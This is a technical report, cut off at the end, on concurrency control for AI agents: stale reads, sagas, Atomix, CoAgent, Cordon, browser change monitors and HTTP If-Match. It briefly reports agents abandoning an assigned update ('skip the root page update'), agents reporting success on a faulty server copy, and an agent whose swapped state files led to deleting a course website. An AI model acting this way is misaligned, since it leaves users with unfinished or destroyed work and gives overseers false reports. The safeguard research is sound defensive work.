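Compensation undoes a step's effect without restoring the earlier data. Reserving 5,600 euros reduces the unspent budget from 6,000 to 400. If another agent then returns goods for a 300-euro refund, the balance rises to 700. The compensating step C₁ must add 5,600, bringing the balance to 6,300, because writing back the original 6,000 would erase the refund.

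A saga gives up isolation between its steps. Other transactions can read and change the data after each step, so a price that the agent read before step T₁ may be out of date by step T₂. After a crash, the system can resume a saga from a saved copy of the program's state, which would still contain the old price. The resumed saga would use that price unless the program read the price again.

Compensation can itself fail, for instance because of a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a programmer repair it by hand. Other transactions don't have to wait for the repair because the saga holds no locks.

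Some steps cannot be fully undone. Gray calls these "real" actions and gives the example of a machine dispensing cash. Garcia-Molina and Salem mention firing a missile. They suggest correcting a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem. An agent that has emailed the wrong delivery date can do the same, but the client may already have arranged for someone to receive the chairs on 12 June.

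Gray's rule is to delay real actions until the transaction commits, so that an aborted transaction never sends an email about an order the database has cancelled. The rule doesn't keep the email's contents current, so if the delivery date changes while the email is waiting, the client still gets the old date.

### Khan's four anomalies

Khan adapts these ideas to several agents that share a data store. Each operation has a read phase, a generation phase in which the model works out what to do, and a write phase. Khan defines four ways this can go wrong and gives a small formal example of each.

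Stale generation means committing work based on a stale fact, where another agent made the change. For an operation i by one agent and an operation j by another, both involving a value c, the conditions are

read timeᵢ < write timeⱼ < write timeᵢ and value readᵢ(c) ≠ value writtenⱼ(c)

In Khan's hypothetical example, a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June. While it drafts the booking request, another agent changes the date to 21 June because the user asked, and the first agent still books the flight for the 14th.

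The phantom-tool anomaly concerns the agent's tools. An agent might plan to order the chairs with an express-order tool, but an administrator removes the tool while the model is still writing the request. The agent then calls a tool that no longer exists.

In a causal cascade, the system cancels one operation but not another that relied on it. For example, one agent orders chairs to be delivered on 12 June, and a second agent books an assembler for that day. If the system cancels the order but not the booking, the assembler arrives with no chairs to assemble.

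Tool-effect reordering means that an agent's actions take effect in a different order than intended. Suppose an agent updates the client's main contact and then emails "the main contact". If the email goes out before the update takes effect, the old contact receives it.

Khan confirms that a snapshot alone doesn't prevent stale generation. The software also has to make sure that the values an agent read are unchanged when it commits. In 300 test sessions with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% or 100% of cases, depending on the kind of task. Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce such results, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in practice. An old value doesn't always matter. Showing the agent the new value changed its decision in between 0% and 100% of the flagged cases, depending on the agent's role.

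Khan's software prevented causal cascades in all 120 live sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew a plan, but the tests for phantom tools and reordering used simulated schedules without live models. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, Khan also reproduced a related fault in which one update silently erased another. None of the four anomalies covers copy drift, since a database can keep a stored date unchanged while the model writes a different one in an email.

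### The supplier's price is outside

These guarantees apply only within the system that enforces them. So far the chair price and the orders have shared a database, but the office manager's agent buys from another company. If the agent stores "140 euros" in the office's database, it can lock that row or check its version, but the supplier can still change the price.

Gray illustrates the same limit with a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels for a customer. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each booking is a separate deal with another organisation. Once a deal is complete, the travel agent can't abort it alone and has to ask for a cancellation. Pat Helland makes a similar distinction in his 2005 paper on software services, *Data on the Outside versus Data on the Inside*. According to acolyer's summary, Helland argues that data inside a service needs very different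 treatment from data that services exchange.

The office's database can therefore stop two agents from spending the same 6,000 euros, but it can't prevent the supplier from raising the price to 155 euros or alert the agent to the increase, because that change happens in the supplier's own system.

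## How can an agent's tool calls be grouped into transactions?

Software placed between an agent and its tools can group several calls into one transaction. It records what each call reads and changes, and delays any irreversible effects until after a final check. This can stop two agents from overwriting each other's work, or prevent an email from being sent about a failed order. But the software tracks only the calls that pass through it, so it won't detect on its own that an outside supplier has changed a price.

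### Why database transactions fit agents badly

Agents' transactions last much longer than typical database transactions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATCC*, measured a flight-booking agent whose database transactions took about 20 seconds on average, while the ordinary transactions running alongside them took about 0.3 milliseconds. Other agents work for hours, which makes long lock waits and failed optimistic checks much more likely.

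It's also hard to list what an agent has relied on. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents search whole code repositories or list every item in a system before they settle on a plan. Locking everything the agent read locks far more than the task needs, while checking it all at the end means one irrelevant change can cancel the whole run. A developer can't write the list in advance either, because the agent decides what to read next from what it has just found. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the same flight request, the plans overlapped by less than half.

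Retries can also be slow and expensive. Escriva writes in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, an engineering report from the database company Chroma, that a database transaction reruns the same code in milliseconds, while an agent has to search and reason again from scratch, which takes minutes and may cost dollars. In the flight tests, recovering from one cancelled booking often meant repeating more than eight queries, and the worst case wasted about 100,000 tokens.

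Finally, optimistic methods make changes on a private copy first, and many outside systems don't offer one. For example, an order takes effect when the supplier receives it.

Lyu and colleagues measured the combined overhead on ten pairs of office and server tasks, each built to make two agents conflict. With locks, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have one after the other. With optimistic checks, they were slower still and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Agents that seldom touch the same data would have much less overhead.

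### Coordination failures that are really timing failures

*Position*, a set of slides from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that many failures blamed on poor coordination between agents are concurrency failures. An agent acts correctly on the information it read, but another agent has since changed that information. In the slides' example, one agent reads a file and starts writing code that calls a function named f_A. A second agent renames the function func_A in the meantime, so the new code crashes.

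Lyu and colleagues recorded a similar failure on a live group of servers. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version, and another had to create a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty version before the repair and used it in the copy, while the first had listed the services before the copy existed. Both reported success, but the copy was still faulty and ready to receive users. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with the right version.

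Better models alone wouldn't fix this, according to *Position*, because a model takes seconds or minutes to respond and other agents can change the shared data several times in between. The examples are convincing but don't show how many coordination failures have this cause. The 41% to 87% failure rates cited in the slides for multi-agent systems cover failures of every kind, and the slides include the caveat that current tests can't separate a lack of ability from a concurrency problem.

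### How Atomix settles a group of calls

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, put a short piece of code called an adapter in front of each tool. The adapter names the resources that a call reads or changes and gives each effect a unique key, so that a retry doesn't repeat it. It also assigns the effect to a class:

- Reversible effects, such as a refundable hotel booking, happen at once. The adapter supplies a way to undo them, sometimes for a fee.
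- Bufferable effects, such as writing a local file, wait until the transaction commits.
- Irreversible effects, such as an email or a bank transfer, also wait, and the call doesn't leave the adapter before then.

When Atomix holds a call back, the agent gets a provisional reply that the call is staged or queued, and carries on. The transaction then goes through five steps:

1. While the transaction is open, Atomix records every resource the agent reads, with its version number, and every effect.
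2. Once all the calls have returned, the harness seals the transaction. If another read or effect turns up after that, Atomix aborts.
3. Atomix waits until no earlier transaction can still change any of the recorded resources.
4. It checks that the version numbers are the same as when the agent read the resources. It then runs the developer's own check, if there is one.
5. If everything passes, Atomix releases the held effects and accepts the reversible ones as final. Otherwise it discards the held effects and undoes the reversible ones, starting with the latest.

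Sealing has to come before waiting, because Atomix can't tell which earlier work matters while the list of resources is still growing. For the wait itself, Atomix numbers transactions in order. Let e(T) be the highest number attached to anything in transaction T, and R(T) the set of resources that T read or may change. Each resource r has a marker, frontier(r), and T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

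The harness may move a resource's marker up to e only after every transaction on that resource with a number below e has committed or aborted. T therefore waits only for earlier transactions on the resources it uses.

If one agent is cancelling a customer's order while another, with a later number, is changing the delivery address, the second agent's transaction waits for the cancellation. Its version check then fails, so Atomix aborts the transaction and runs it again on the cancelled order. An agent handling a different order doesn't wait for either.

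### Atomix under injected faults

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and made each tool call fail with a fixed probability. They used five kinds of fault:

- The call fails before it does anything.
- The call takes effect, but the reply gets lost.
- The attempt to undo an effect fails.
- The same call arrives twice.
- The call times out.

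A lost reply is especially troublesome for a purchase. If the supplier has accepted the order but the agent gets an error, retrying without checking places a second order, bringing the total to 80 chairs. A run therefore counted as a clean success only if it completed the task and left no duplicate or partly undone effects.

| Method | Clean success, 10% of calls faulty | Clean success, 30% of calls faulty |
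|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% |
| Restore a saved state and replay | 63% | 53% |
| Reserve, then confirm or cancel | 40% | 3% |
| Saga with compensation | 37% | 7% |
| No transactions | 27% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 30 runs. Three more methods, not in the table, scored 3% to 7% at the higher fault rate. Mohammadi and colleagues give a range of 0–7% for the other methods, but that range excludes replay, which did about as well as Atomix. In a larger test of 114 runs, the two scored 59% and 54%, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.50).

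Atomix's wide lead over the other methods is also partly specific to τ-bench. On web-browsing tasks with 30% of calls faulty, Atomix reached 57%, compared with 48% for a method that combines locks with a rollback log. On desktop tasks, the figures were 37% and 32%. Mohammadi and colleagues chose the fault rates to stress the methods, and real tools should fail much less often.

Atomix has a clearer advantage over replay when an effect can't be undone. In each of 500 trials, an agent tried to send an email from a transaction that should not have gone through. Atomix let none of the emails out, while replay let out 200, sagas 400, and an agent without transactions all 500. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods also stopped every unwanted email, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

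None of the five faults changes a fact that the agent has already read, so the success rates measure how well Atomix handles failing tools but not out-of-date prices.

### Checking where an effect came from

A group of calls can go wrong even when only one agent is involved. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to a team channel. Each call looks reasonable, but together they may send the key to people who shouldn't have it.

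Cordon holds the effects of the whole task until it can check them together. File changes go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which result led to which, so the message in the outbox has a link back to the log, even if the summary no longer contains the exact key.

At the end, Cordon validates the transaction against three things: the user's current intent I, the authority A that the user has given the agent, and the system's policy P. With C = (I, A, P), the rule is

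commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

E stands for the outside effects, W for the local writes and D for the local deletions. The transaction may commit only if it passes validation, its outside effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still restore the local files. Validation includes nine rules. One forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised recipient, and another ties each human approval to a single action, destination and period.

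In 45 test workflows, an unprotected agent carried out the risky action every time. Defences modelled on existing products, such as prompt filters and sandboxes, stopped 14 of these actions before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, which makes its perfect score less impressive. On two ordinary test suites, agents with Cordon did about as well as agents without it, so it doesn't seem to interfere with harmless work. When a person approved every risky step, the average task took 31 seconds, up from 26.

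### Telling the agent about a conflict

Atomix reruns a transaction when a version check fails, which repeats the compute-intensive reasoning. CoAgent, by Lyu and colleagues, notifies the agent of what has changed and lets it repair its own work.

CoAgent runs agents at the same time but gives them a fixed order when they start. When an agent reads something, CoAgent shows it the changes made by agents earlier in the order and hides those made by later ones. If an earlier agent then changes something that a later agent has already read, the later agent gets a notification with the new value, decides whether the change matters and, if so, redoes only the affected steps.

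Notifications must travel in only one direction. Suppose one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. If each were notified of the other's changes, they would keep correcting their values forever. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x once, the second adjusts y once, and both stop.

When changes reach the outside system in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and applies them again in the right order. It undoes each change with a reverse action that the tool prepares before it runs. Emails and payments have no reverse action, so CoAgent rejects those calls until every earlier agent has committed.

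In the server example, CoAgent notified the second agent as soon as the repair changed the software version, and that agent corrected one setting in its trial copy and kept the rest. The two tasks took 32.8 seconds with CoAgent, compared with 50.2 seconds when run one after the other and 63.7 seconds with optimistic checks. Across all ten pairs of tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly.

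In five of 100 trials, the agent got the notification but misjudged whether it mattered. CoAgent's guarantee holds only if the notified agent judges correctly, unlike a database's, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Still, 95% accuracy is a good result for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, and it fits the finding in EnvOS that agents do much better when the software shows them the new value.

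Chroma had worse results with a less specific message. An early version of Foundation, its system in which many agents write a shared wiki, used the version-control program Git to handle conflicts. Escriva looked at eight calls that ran into trouble, and in seven the agent gave up after a repeated conflict or after being told to reread the page. One agent wrote, "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update." CoAgent's notification identifies the object and includes its new value, which leaves the agent less to do. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

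### Locking late, or keeping half-finished work

Zhou and colleagues' system, ATCC, works inside a single database and reduces the number of wasted runs. In the flight bookings, about half of the agent's queries came in an early phase of broad searching, while the final phase touched only 3% of the rows but made more than 90% of the changes. ATCC therefore lets an agent start without locks. As the run gets longer and repeating it would waste more work, ATCC begins to lock rows, especially those that other transactions often change. Before locking a row the agent has already read, it checks whether the row has changed and, if so, aborts the transaction. When two transactions need the same lock, the one with more work to lose usually gets it.

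The abstract reports gains of "up to four orders of magnitude" in completed agent transactions, measured on artificial workloads where almost no agents finished under some rival methods. With the flight-booking agent, ATCC completed about twice as many transactions as a standard locking method and 2.5 times as many as a standard optimistic one. Zhou and colleagues estimate from the number of aborted runs that ATCC also used about 60% fewer tokens than the optimistic method.

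Foundation's current method, Fission, does not undo any edits. An agent locks each wiki page when it first reads it. If an agent with an older batch of work needs that page, the agent with the newer batch must release its locks, but its edits stay. When it tries again, it finds those edits and continues from there.

This suits a wiki, where a partial update is usually better than none, but it works poorly for buying chairs. If the purchase stopped halfway, 5,600 euros might stay set aside with no order placed, or the client might hear about chairs that were never bought.

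### What counts as a transaction?

These systems use the same word for different things. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, offer a general definition. A transaction is a limited series of steps towards a task,

τ = ⟨r₁, …, rₙ⟩, with rᵢ = (cᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ)

where c is the text and tools available to the model at that step, a is the action it takes, and f is the feedback it gets. The transaction commits only if it meets the conditions of the task and keeps to all the rules about what its effects must mean. Otherwise the system rolls back or compensates for its effects, so that no invalid ones remain.

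This definition requires more than Atomix provides. Atomix checks for conflicts, but it can still commit a transaction that makes no sense. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 invalid transactions, it committed all of them, and it stopped all 22 only after they added their own check. Cordon comes closer to the definition because it also takes the user's intent into account. But its rules are mostly about data flow, permission and recovery, so a transaction could satisfy them and still fail at the task.

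No software can roll back an email that a client has already read, so a system can meet this definition only if it delays such effects until the commit.

Sun and colleagues built an agent on these principles and tested it on 104 data-analysis tasks. The agent repeats a step if a small second model finds too little evidence for the choices made. It scored 74.6% with one model and 77.4% with another, compared with 64.0% and 74.2% for Claude Code. The tasks used fixed data files and involved no purchases or messages, so the results don't show whether the design would protect an order.

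### The order for 40 chairs in Atomix

Applied to the chairs, Atomix's classes might look like this:

| Call | Class | What happens before the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the price and delivery date | read only | Atomix records the product page and its version number |
| Set aside 5,600 euros in the office budget | reversible | happens at once, and Atomix releases the money on an abort |
| Place an order that the supplier lets buyers cancel | reversible | happens at once, and Atomix cancels it on an abort |
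| Place an order that is final | irreversible | waits for the final check |
| Save a note in the office's files | bufferable | waits for the commit |
| Email the client | irreversible | waits for the final check |

Suppose the supplier accepts the order at 09:40 at the current price, and the agent can cancel it. The confirmation shows 155 euros a chair, or 6,200 in total. Atomix has no rule about the manager's limit of 6,000 euros, but a developer can add a final check that compares the confirmed total with it. The check fails, so Atomix cancels the order, releases the money, and discards the email before anyone sees it. The supplier has already seen the order and may charge a fee.

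If the order is final, Atomix holds it and the agent gets only a provisional reply. With no confirmation to compare with the limit, the developer's check has to read the supplier's price again. The agent also can't put an order number in the email, because the supplier hasn't issued one. A sensible solution is two transactions, one for the order and another for the email after the confirmation arrives.

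Keeping the order and the email in one transaction can also leave it half finished, because Atomix releases held effects one at a time. If the order goes through but the email keeps failing, Atomix can't take the order back. It stops, records which effect went out and which didn't, and leaves the rest to a person. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can avoid this, because the supplier and the email service would both have to support a shared commit.

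### Would any of these systems notice the new price?

If the supplier raises the price from 140 to 155 euros on its own website, none of these systems will detect the change without an extra check.

| System | Changes it can detect | Does it cover the supplier's price? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | changes committed through Atomix | no |
| CoAgent | changes by agents that use its registered tools | no |
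| ATCC | committed changes in its own database | only if the price list is in that database |
| Fission | none needed, since it locks the wiki pages an agent reads | no |
| Cordon | effects that break its rules on origin, authority and recovery | no |

Atomix's version check doesn't catch a price that the supplier has changed. Mohammadi and colleagues write that Atomix aborts on a "stale read", but Atomix keeps the version numbers itself and raises a resource's number only when one of its own transactions commits a change to that resource. The supplier's update doesn't go through Atomix, so the product page keeps its old number and the order passes the check.

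Cordon can trace the figure of 140 euros back to the supplier's page, which helps people find out later what went wrong, but none of its nine rules requires the page to still show that figure. Chen and colleagues list "dynamically changing services" among the things that may fall outside Cordon's protection.

Atomix's final check is the best place to read the price again, because it runs after the wait and just before Atomix releases the held effects. The developer has to write this check, and the supplier has to offer a way to read the current price.

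### Calls that go around, and labels that are wrong

A transaction system also can't protect a call that doesn't go through it. If the agent has a web browser as well as the purchasing tool, it might order the chairs through the supplier's website, and Atomix would have no record of the order. The same is true when a colleague phones the supplier to change the delivery date.

The systems handle this differently. Atomix assumes that every call goes through an adapter. Cordon blocks tools it doesn't support, or records that an action went beyond its control. CoAgent doesn't give its working agents an open command line. When one of them needs a new command, a separate agent called ToolSmith turns the command into a registered tool, listing what it reads and changes and adding a reverse action. This stops working agents from bypassing the system through an open command line, but CoAgent then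 depends on ToolSmith's lists being right.

Wrong labels are just as serious. In the email trials, Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave Atomix the wrong class for the email tool, and 300 of the 500 bad emails went out. They also tried several labelling errors in separate sets of 200 trials:

| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Names too many resources | no violations |
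| Names too few resources | 66 broken data rules |
| Puts an effect in the wrong class | 17 irreversible effects released wrongly |
| Has no way to undo an effect | 35 irreversible effects released wrongly |

Developers can easily name too few resources. If the order tool's adapter lists the order but omits the office budget, Atomix detects no conflict between an agent buying chairs and another buying desks, and both can spend the same 6,000 euros. Naming too many resources only makes some agents wait unnecessarily. A developer who isn't sure whether to list a resource should therefore list it, and should treat an effect as irreversible until someone has shown that the tool can undo it.

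## How well does a check just before the action work?

A check just before an action catches most changes that an agent would otherwise miss. When the agent's own software does the checking, the fact can still change in the fraction of a second between the check and the action. That gap closes only if the system that holds the fact checks it and carries out the action as a single step. A web service can do this for its own records, but not for a fact that another company holds.

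### Ten agents on pages that change

Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb, a test for agents that operate a web browser. It has 14 cases: nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule while the agent decides what to do, and five live websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance. The cases cover three kinds of change:

- **Layout:** for example, a carousel rotates from one advertisement to the next.
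- **Data:** a plane ticket goes from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600.
- **Expiring states:** a one-time login code runs out before the agent submits it.

The ten agents differed only on the layout cases:

| Kind of change | Cases | Failed by the three agents that select page elements | Failed by the seven agents that click screen positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Data | 7 | 7 | 7 |
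| Expiring states | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Some agents click on a screen position, such as 400 pixels from the left and 300 from the top. If an advertisement loads late and pushes the page down, something else is now at that position. Other agents identify a button through the page's code, so the browser can find it wherever it has moved. If the button is gone, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. How an agent clicks matters more than what it sees. The agent Midscene reads the page's code as well as screenshots but clicks by position, and it failed all five layout cases.

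Selecting the right button protects against a changed reference but not against a stale fact such as an old price, because the Buy button is the same element at $500 and at $700. In the ticket case, the page after the click doesn't show the new price either, so the agent has no later chance to notice the change.

Some of the data cases are very strict. On Yahoo Finance, the agent has to report Apple's share price, which updates every few seconds, and it fails if the price changes before it answers. A person reading the price aloud would often fail too. The artificial pages change every time, as they do in EnvOS, so the results don't show how often an agent would overpay in practice.

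### Watching the page while the agent plans

Jiang and colleagues' safeguard uses two monitors that browsers already have. It works in four steps:

1. The agent captures the page, and the safeguard starts the monitors. One records changes to the page's text, structure and controls, such as a button that stops accepting clicks. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. The model plans its next action, which typically takes 5 to 15 seconds, while the monitors keep running.
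3. Immediately before the action, the safeguard reads what the monitors have recorded.
4. If they have recorded nothing, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the safeguard cancels it and alerts the user.

The safeguard ignores purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.

Jiang and colleagues tried this on one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. With the safeguard, failures fell from 100% of cases to 0%. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, much like the reminder in EnvOS's clinic task. The safeguard added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

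About 0.13 seconds remain between the final check and the click, which is about 77 times shorter than the gap left by ten seconds of planning. The researchers ran 2,000 more trials in which the page changed around the time of the check. The safeguard missed 2 of 1,000 changes made at a fixed moment and 3 of 1,000 made at a random moment.

They had expected this to be possible from a simple calculation. Suppose the check can fall at any moment between a and b seconds after the agent captures the page, with equal probability, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. The chance that a change at a given time lands in the gap is at most

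w / (b − a)

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, the limit is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. The measured rates were about a tenth of that. The calculation is rough because real planning times don't stay within a fixed range.

### False alarms on busy pages

A safeguard that cancelled every action would also have scored 0%, because the score counts only wrong actions. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many tasks the protected agent finished or how often it stopped unnecessarily. On the Yahoo Finance page, where the price updates every few seconds, the safeguard would cancel almost any action that takes ten seconds to plan. When a login code expires, cancelling prevents a useless attempt but doesn't log the user in.

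The safeguard also cancels an action after any recorded change, wherever on the page it happens. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and similar updates can cause unnecessary pauses. Suppose a shop's page changes this way at random, once every 30 seconds on average, and each action takes ten seconds to plan. By the formula used earlier for database transactions, the chance of no alarm is 72% for one action and about 0.1% for 20 in a row, so nearly every 20-action task would stop at least once. A user who gets several alerts about advertisements may start to dismiss all alerts, including one about a price change.

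A narrower check could compare only the price, the quantity and the order button. It would raise far fewer alarms, but it would miss a new delivery charge announced elsewhere on the page. Alternatively, the agent could read the page and plan again after a change, and alert the user only if its decision is different.

The test was also small. After ten runs of a case without a failure, the true failure rate for that case could still be up to 26%, and after 140 such runs across all the cases, the average rate could still be up to about 2%. The 2,000 timed trials are stronger evidence that the safeguard rarely misses a change, although they too involved only one agent.

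The safeguard also detects only changes that reach the page. If the supplier raises the chair price in its database while the open page still shows 140 euros, the monitors record nothing and the order goes ahead. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent attach a condition to a click, such as the state of the button, and carry out the click only if the condition holds. This would close the gap between the agent's check and its click, but the page could still be out of date.

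### Fusing two tool calls into one

Agents that call tools directly have a similar gap between one call and the next. According to Rashidi's 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Lilienthal and Hong published the first study devoted to this gap in August 2025. Of the 39 papers in the survey, only theirs and the browser study deal with it.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences on agents running GPT-4o, a model since superseded. They used the 66 tasks described earlier, 56 of which they judged vulnerable. One defence rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check a fact and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, perhaps because the requests were so specific that they left little choice of tools.

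Another defence used a program to monitor the agent for risky pairs of calls, such as reading a calendar and then adding an event. GPT-4o had labelled the pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions. The program detected only 14% of the agent's vulnerable plans. Whether a pair is risky depends on the task, which the tool descriptions don't cover.

The most effective defence was to fuse two calls into one tool, which runs both without returning to the model in between. In the chat environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because nearly all of the gap had been the model's thinking time. For the chairs, a fused tool could read the price, compare it with a limit of 150 euros and place the order. The decision has to be simple enough for a program to make, because the price no longer reaches the model before the order goes out.

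With all three defences, the share of executed runs with the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. Out of 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the tasks. It may include only the runs that the detector flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, both percentages are far too low. The narrower gap is therefore a more reliable result than the drop from 12% to 8%.

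### Why a shorter gap is still a gap

A fused tool still reads the record before acting on it, and someone else can change the record in the 0.07 seconds between, although Lilienthal and Hong describe the tool as atomic, meaning that nothing can come between its steps. CWE recommends that programmers who can't check and act in a single step keep the gap short, but warns that this "will not fix the problem".

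How much the remaining gap matters depends on how fast the fact changes. For changes at random times, the formula for database transactions gives these chances:

| Average time between changes | Chance of a change in 10 seconds | Chance of a change in 0.13 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A week, perhaps a delivery date | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 4.7 million |
| An hour, perhaps a busy shop's price | 1 in 360 | 1 in 28,000 |
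| Three seconds, perhaps a share price | 96% | 4% |

For a single order of chairs, a gap of 0.13 seconds is good enough. If prices changed hourly, a marketplace that handled a million such orders a day would still process about 36 at an old price. For a share price that changes every three seconds, one order in 25 would use an old price.

An agent gets no warning when something changes between the check and the action. CWE therefore advises checking again after the action to confirm that it had the intended effect. For the chairs, the agent would compare the price in the supplier's confirmation with the price it expected. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a second model could judge whether the result of each click fits the goal, but they note that its verdicts can vary and that it would slow down every step. A check after the action can reveal a wrong order, but someone still has to cancel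 it.

### Letting the server test the condition

A server can close the gap for its own records by testing the condition itself. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to communicate with web servers, has long supported this through conditional requests. The program includes a condition in its request, and the server tests it before making the change. This applies optimistic concurrency control to web services. One purpose given in the 2014 version of the standard, edited by Fielding, is to prevent "lost updates", in which one program accidentally overwrites another's change.

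The condition relies on a label called an ETag, which the server attaches to each version of a record. The label can be any string, such as the 32-digit example in Cint's *if match etag* (2025), a guide from a market-research company. The agent stores the label when it reads the record and sends it back with its update in a field called If-Match. If the label no longer matches, the server rejects the update with the code 412. A server can also require updates to include a condition and reject those that don't with the code 428, according to MDN's *428 Precondition Required*, a page from a reference site for web developers.

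Suppose the agent has to add the chairs' delivery date to the client's entry in the office's customer database, where each update replaces the whole entry.

| Time | Request | Server's reply | Current label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent reads the entry | 200, with the old contact | "v7" |
| 09:20 | A colleague saves a new contact, with If-Match "v7" | 204, saved | "v8" |
| 09:40 | The agent sends the old entry plus the delivery date, with If-Match "v7" | 412, rejected | "v8" |
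| 09:41 | The agent reads the entry again | 200, with the new contact | "v8" |
| 09:42 | The agent sends the new entry plus the delivery date, with If-Match "v8" | 204, saved | "v9" |

Without the condition, the request at 09:40 would have put the old contact back. The final reply can include the new label (ETag). Under *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, an ETag in the reply to a successful save belongs to the new version, so the agent can use it to make another change without reading the entry again.

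After the rejection at 09:40, the agent still has to decide what to do. Guidelines from OpenStack, an open-source cloud-computing project, leave this decision to the client, which can first read the record again and compare it with its own copy. Software that only fetched the label "v8" and resent the old entry would pass the check and erase the new contact. The retry has to start from the new entry, just as retrying a failed database transaction has to start from current data.

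### Conditions that a server doesn't enforce

The server closes the gap only if it compares the label and saves the change as one step. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) requires that no two requests both pass the check against the same old label and then both save their changes. The rule also covers scheduled jobs, administrators' tools and anything else that can change the record. This is one author's proposal from July 2026, not a standard, but the check can fail without the rule. For example, if an overnight job changes the contact without changing the label, the agent's old label still matches and its update erases the new contact.

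Some servers ignore the If-Match condition. The HTTP standard requires a server to evaluate it before carrying out the request, in a passage that Thomson (2025) discusses on the HTTP working group's mailing list. But Strauss points out on the same list that a server may ignore If-Match for a record that has no ETag. An agent could then send the condition, get a success code and wrongly conclude that nobody else had changed the record. Before relying on a service, a developer should send an update with an outdated ETag to a test record and check that the server rejects it.

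*HTTP Semantics* describes a reply with the code 202 as deliberately noncommittal, because the server has accepted the request but may still refuse it during processing. An agent that gets this code for an order shouldn't tell the client that the chairs are on their way.

### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform, the program involved in the deletion of the course website, can save a plan and carry it out later. According to the program's output in a tutorial by HashiCorp, Terraform's developer, applying the saved plan will perform "exactly these actions". The plan is frozen, so it needs a check that it still fits the current state.

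In the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, kansberry asked how this check works. According to the reply, Terraform attaches two labels to every snapshot of its state file. The lineage identifies the series a snapshot belongs to, and the serial is a number that rises with each new snapshot. A saved plan contains the labels of the snapshot it was based on. When someone applies the plan, Terraform compares them with the latest snapshot's labels and refuses to continue unless both match.

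In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, another user quotes the resulting error message that "the state was changed by another operation after the plan was created". The user had tried to view a plan while Terraform was still applying it. The run had probably changed the state, making its own plan stale. The plan stayed stale even after the run failed. Creating a new plan is the safer way to continue after such a failure, because some of the old plan's changes may already have been made.

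This check can apparently also raise false alarms. kansberry got the error even though the state file's contents and both labels seemed unchanged, and no one in the thread established why.

The comparison covers Terraform's own record of the servers, not the servers themselves. If a colleague enlarges a server through the cloud provider's website, Terraform's labels stay the same and the saved plan still passes. According to HashiCorp's support guide, Terraform plans to reverse such outside changes on its next run. Atomix similarly detects only changes that go through it.

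The check wouldn't have saved the course website either, because the agent proposed the destroy command after it swapped the state files, when there was no mismatch to detect. A plan the agent had saved before the swap would have failed the comparison, because the new computer had started its own series of snapshots.

### Files that changed after the agent read them

A coding tool can apply the same rule to files. When the agent reads a file, the tool stores a fingerprint of the contents, and it computes the fingerprint again before an edit. If the fingerprint has changed, the tool rejects the edit and tells the agent to reread the file. This would prevent the agent from overwriting a person's corrections with an older copy. Such overwriting is one possible cause of the complaints about Cursor. The fingerprint covers the whole file, so an automatic formatter that changes the file after every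 edit would force the agent to reread it each time.

Ordinary files have no equivalent of If-Match, so the tool has to compare first and write afterwards. CWE gives a similar example of a faulty program, which checks when a file was last changed, prints a message and then makes its update. Another program can alter the file between the check and the update. In a coding tool this gap might last only milliseconds, but a person who saves the file at that moment would still lose the change. To close the gap, the tool has to lock the file before it compares the fingerprints, and the person's editor has to respect the lock.

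### A condition for the chair order

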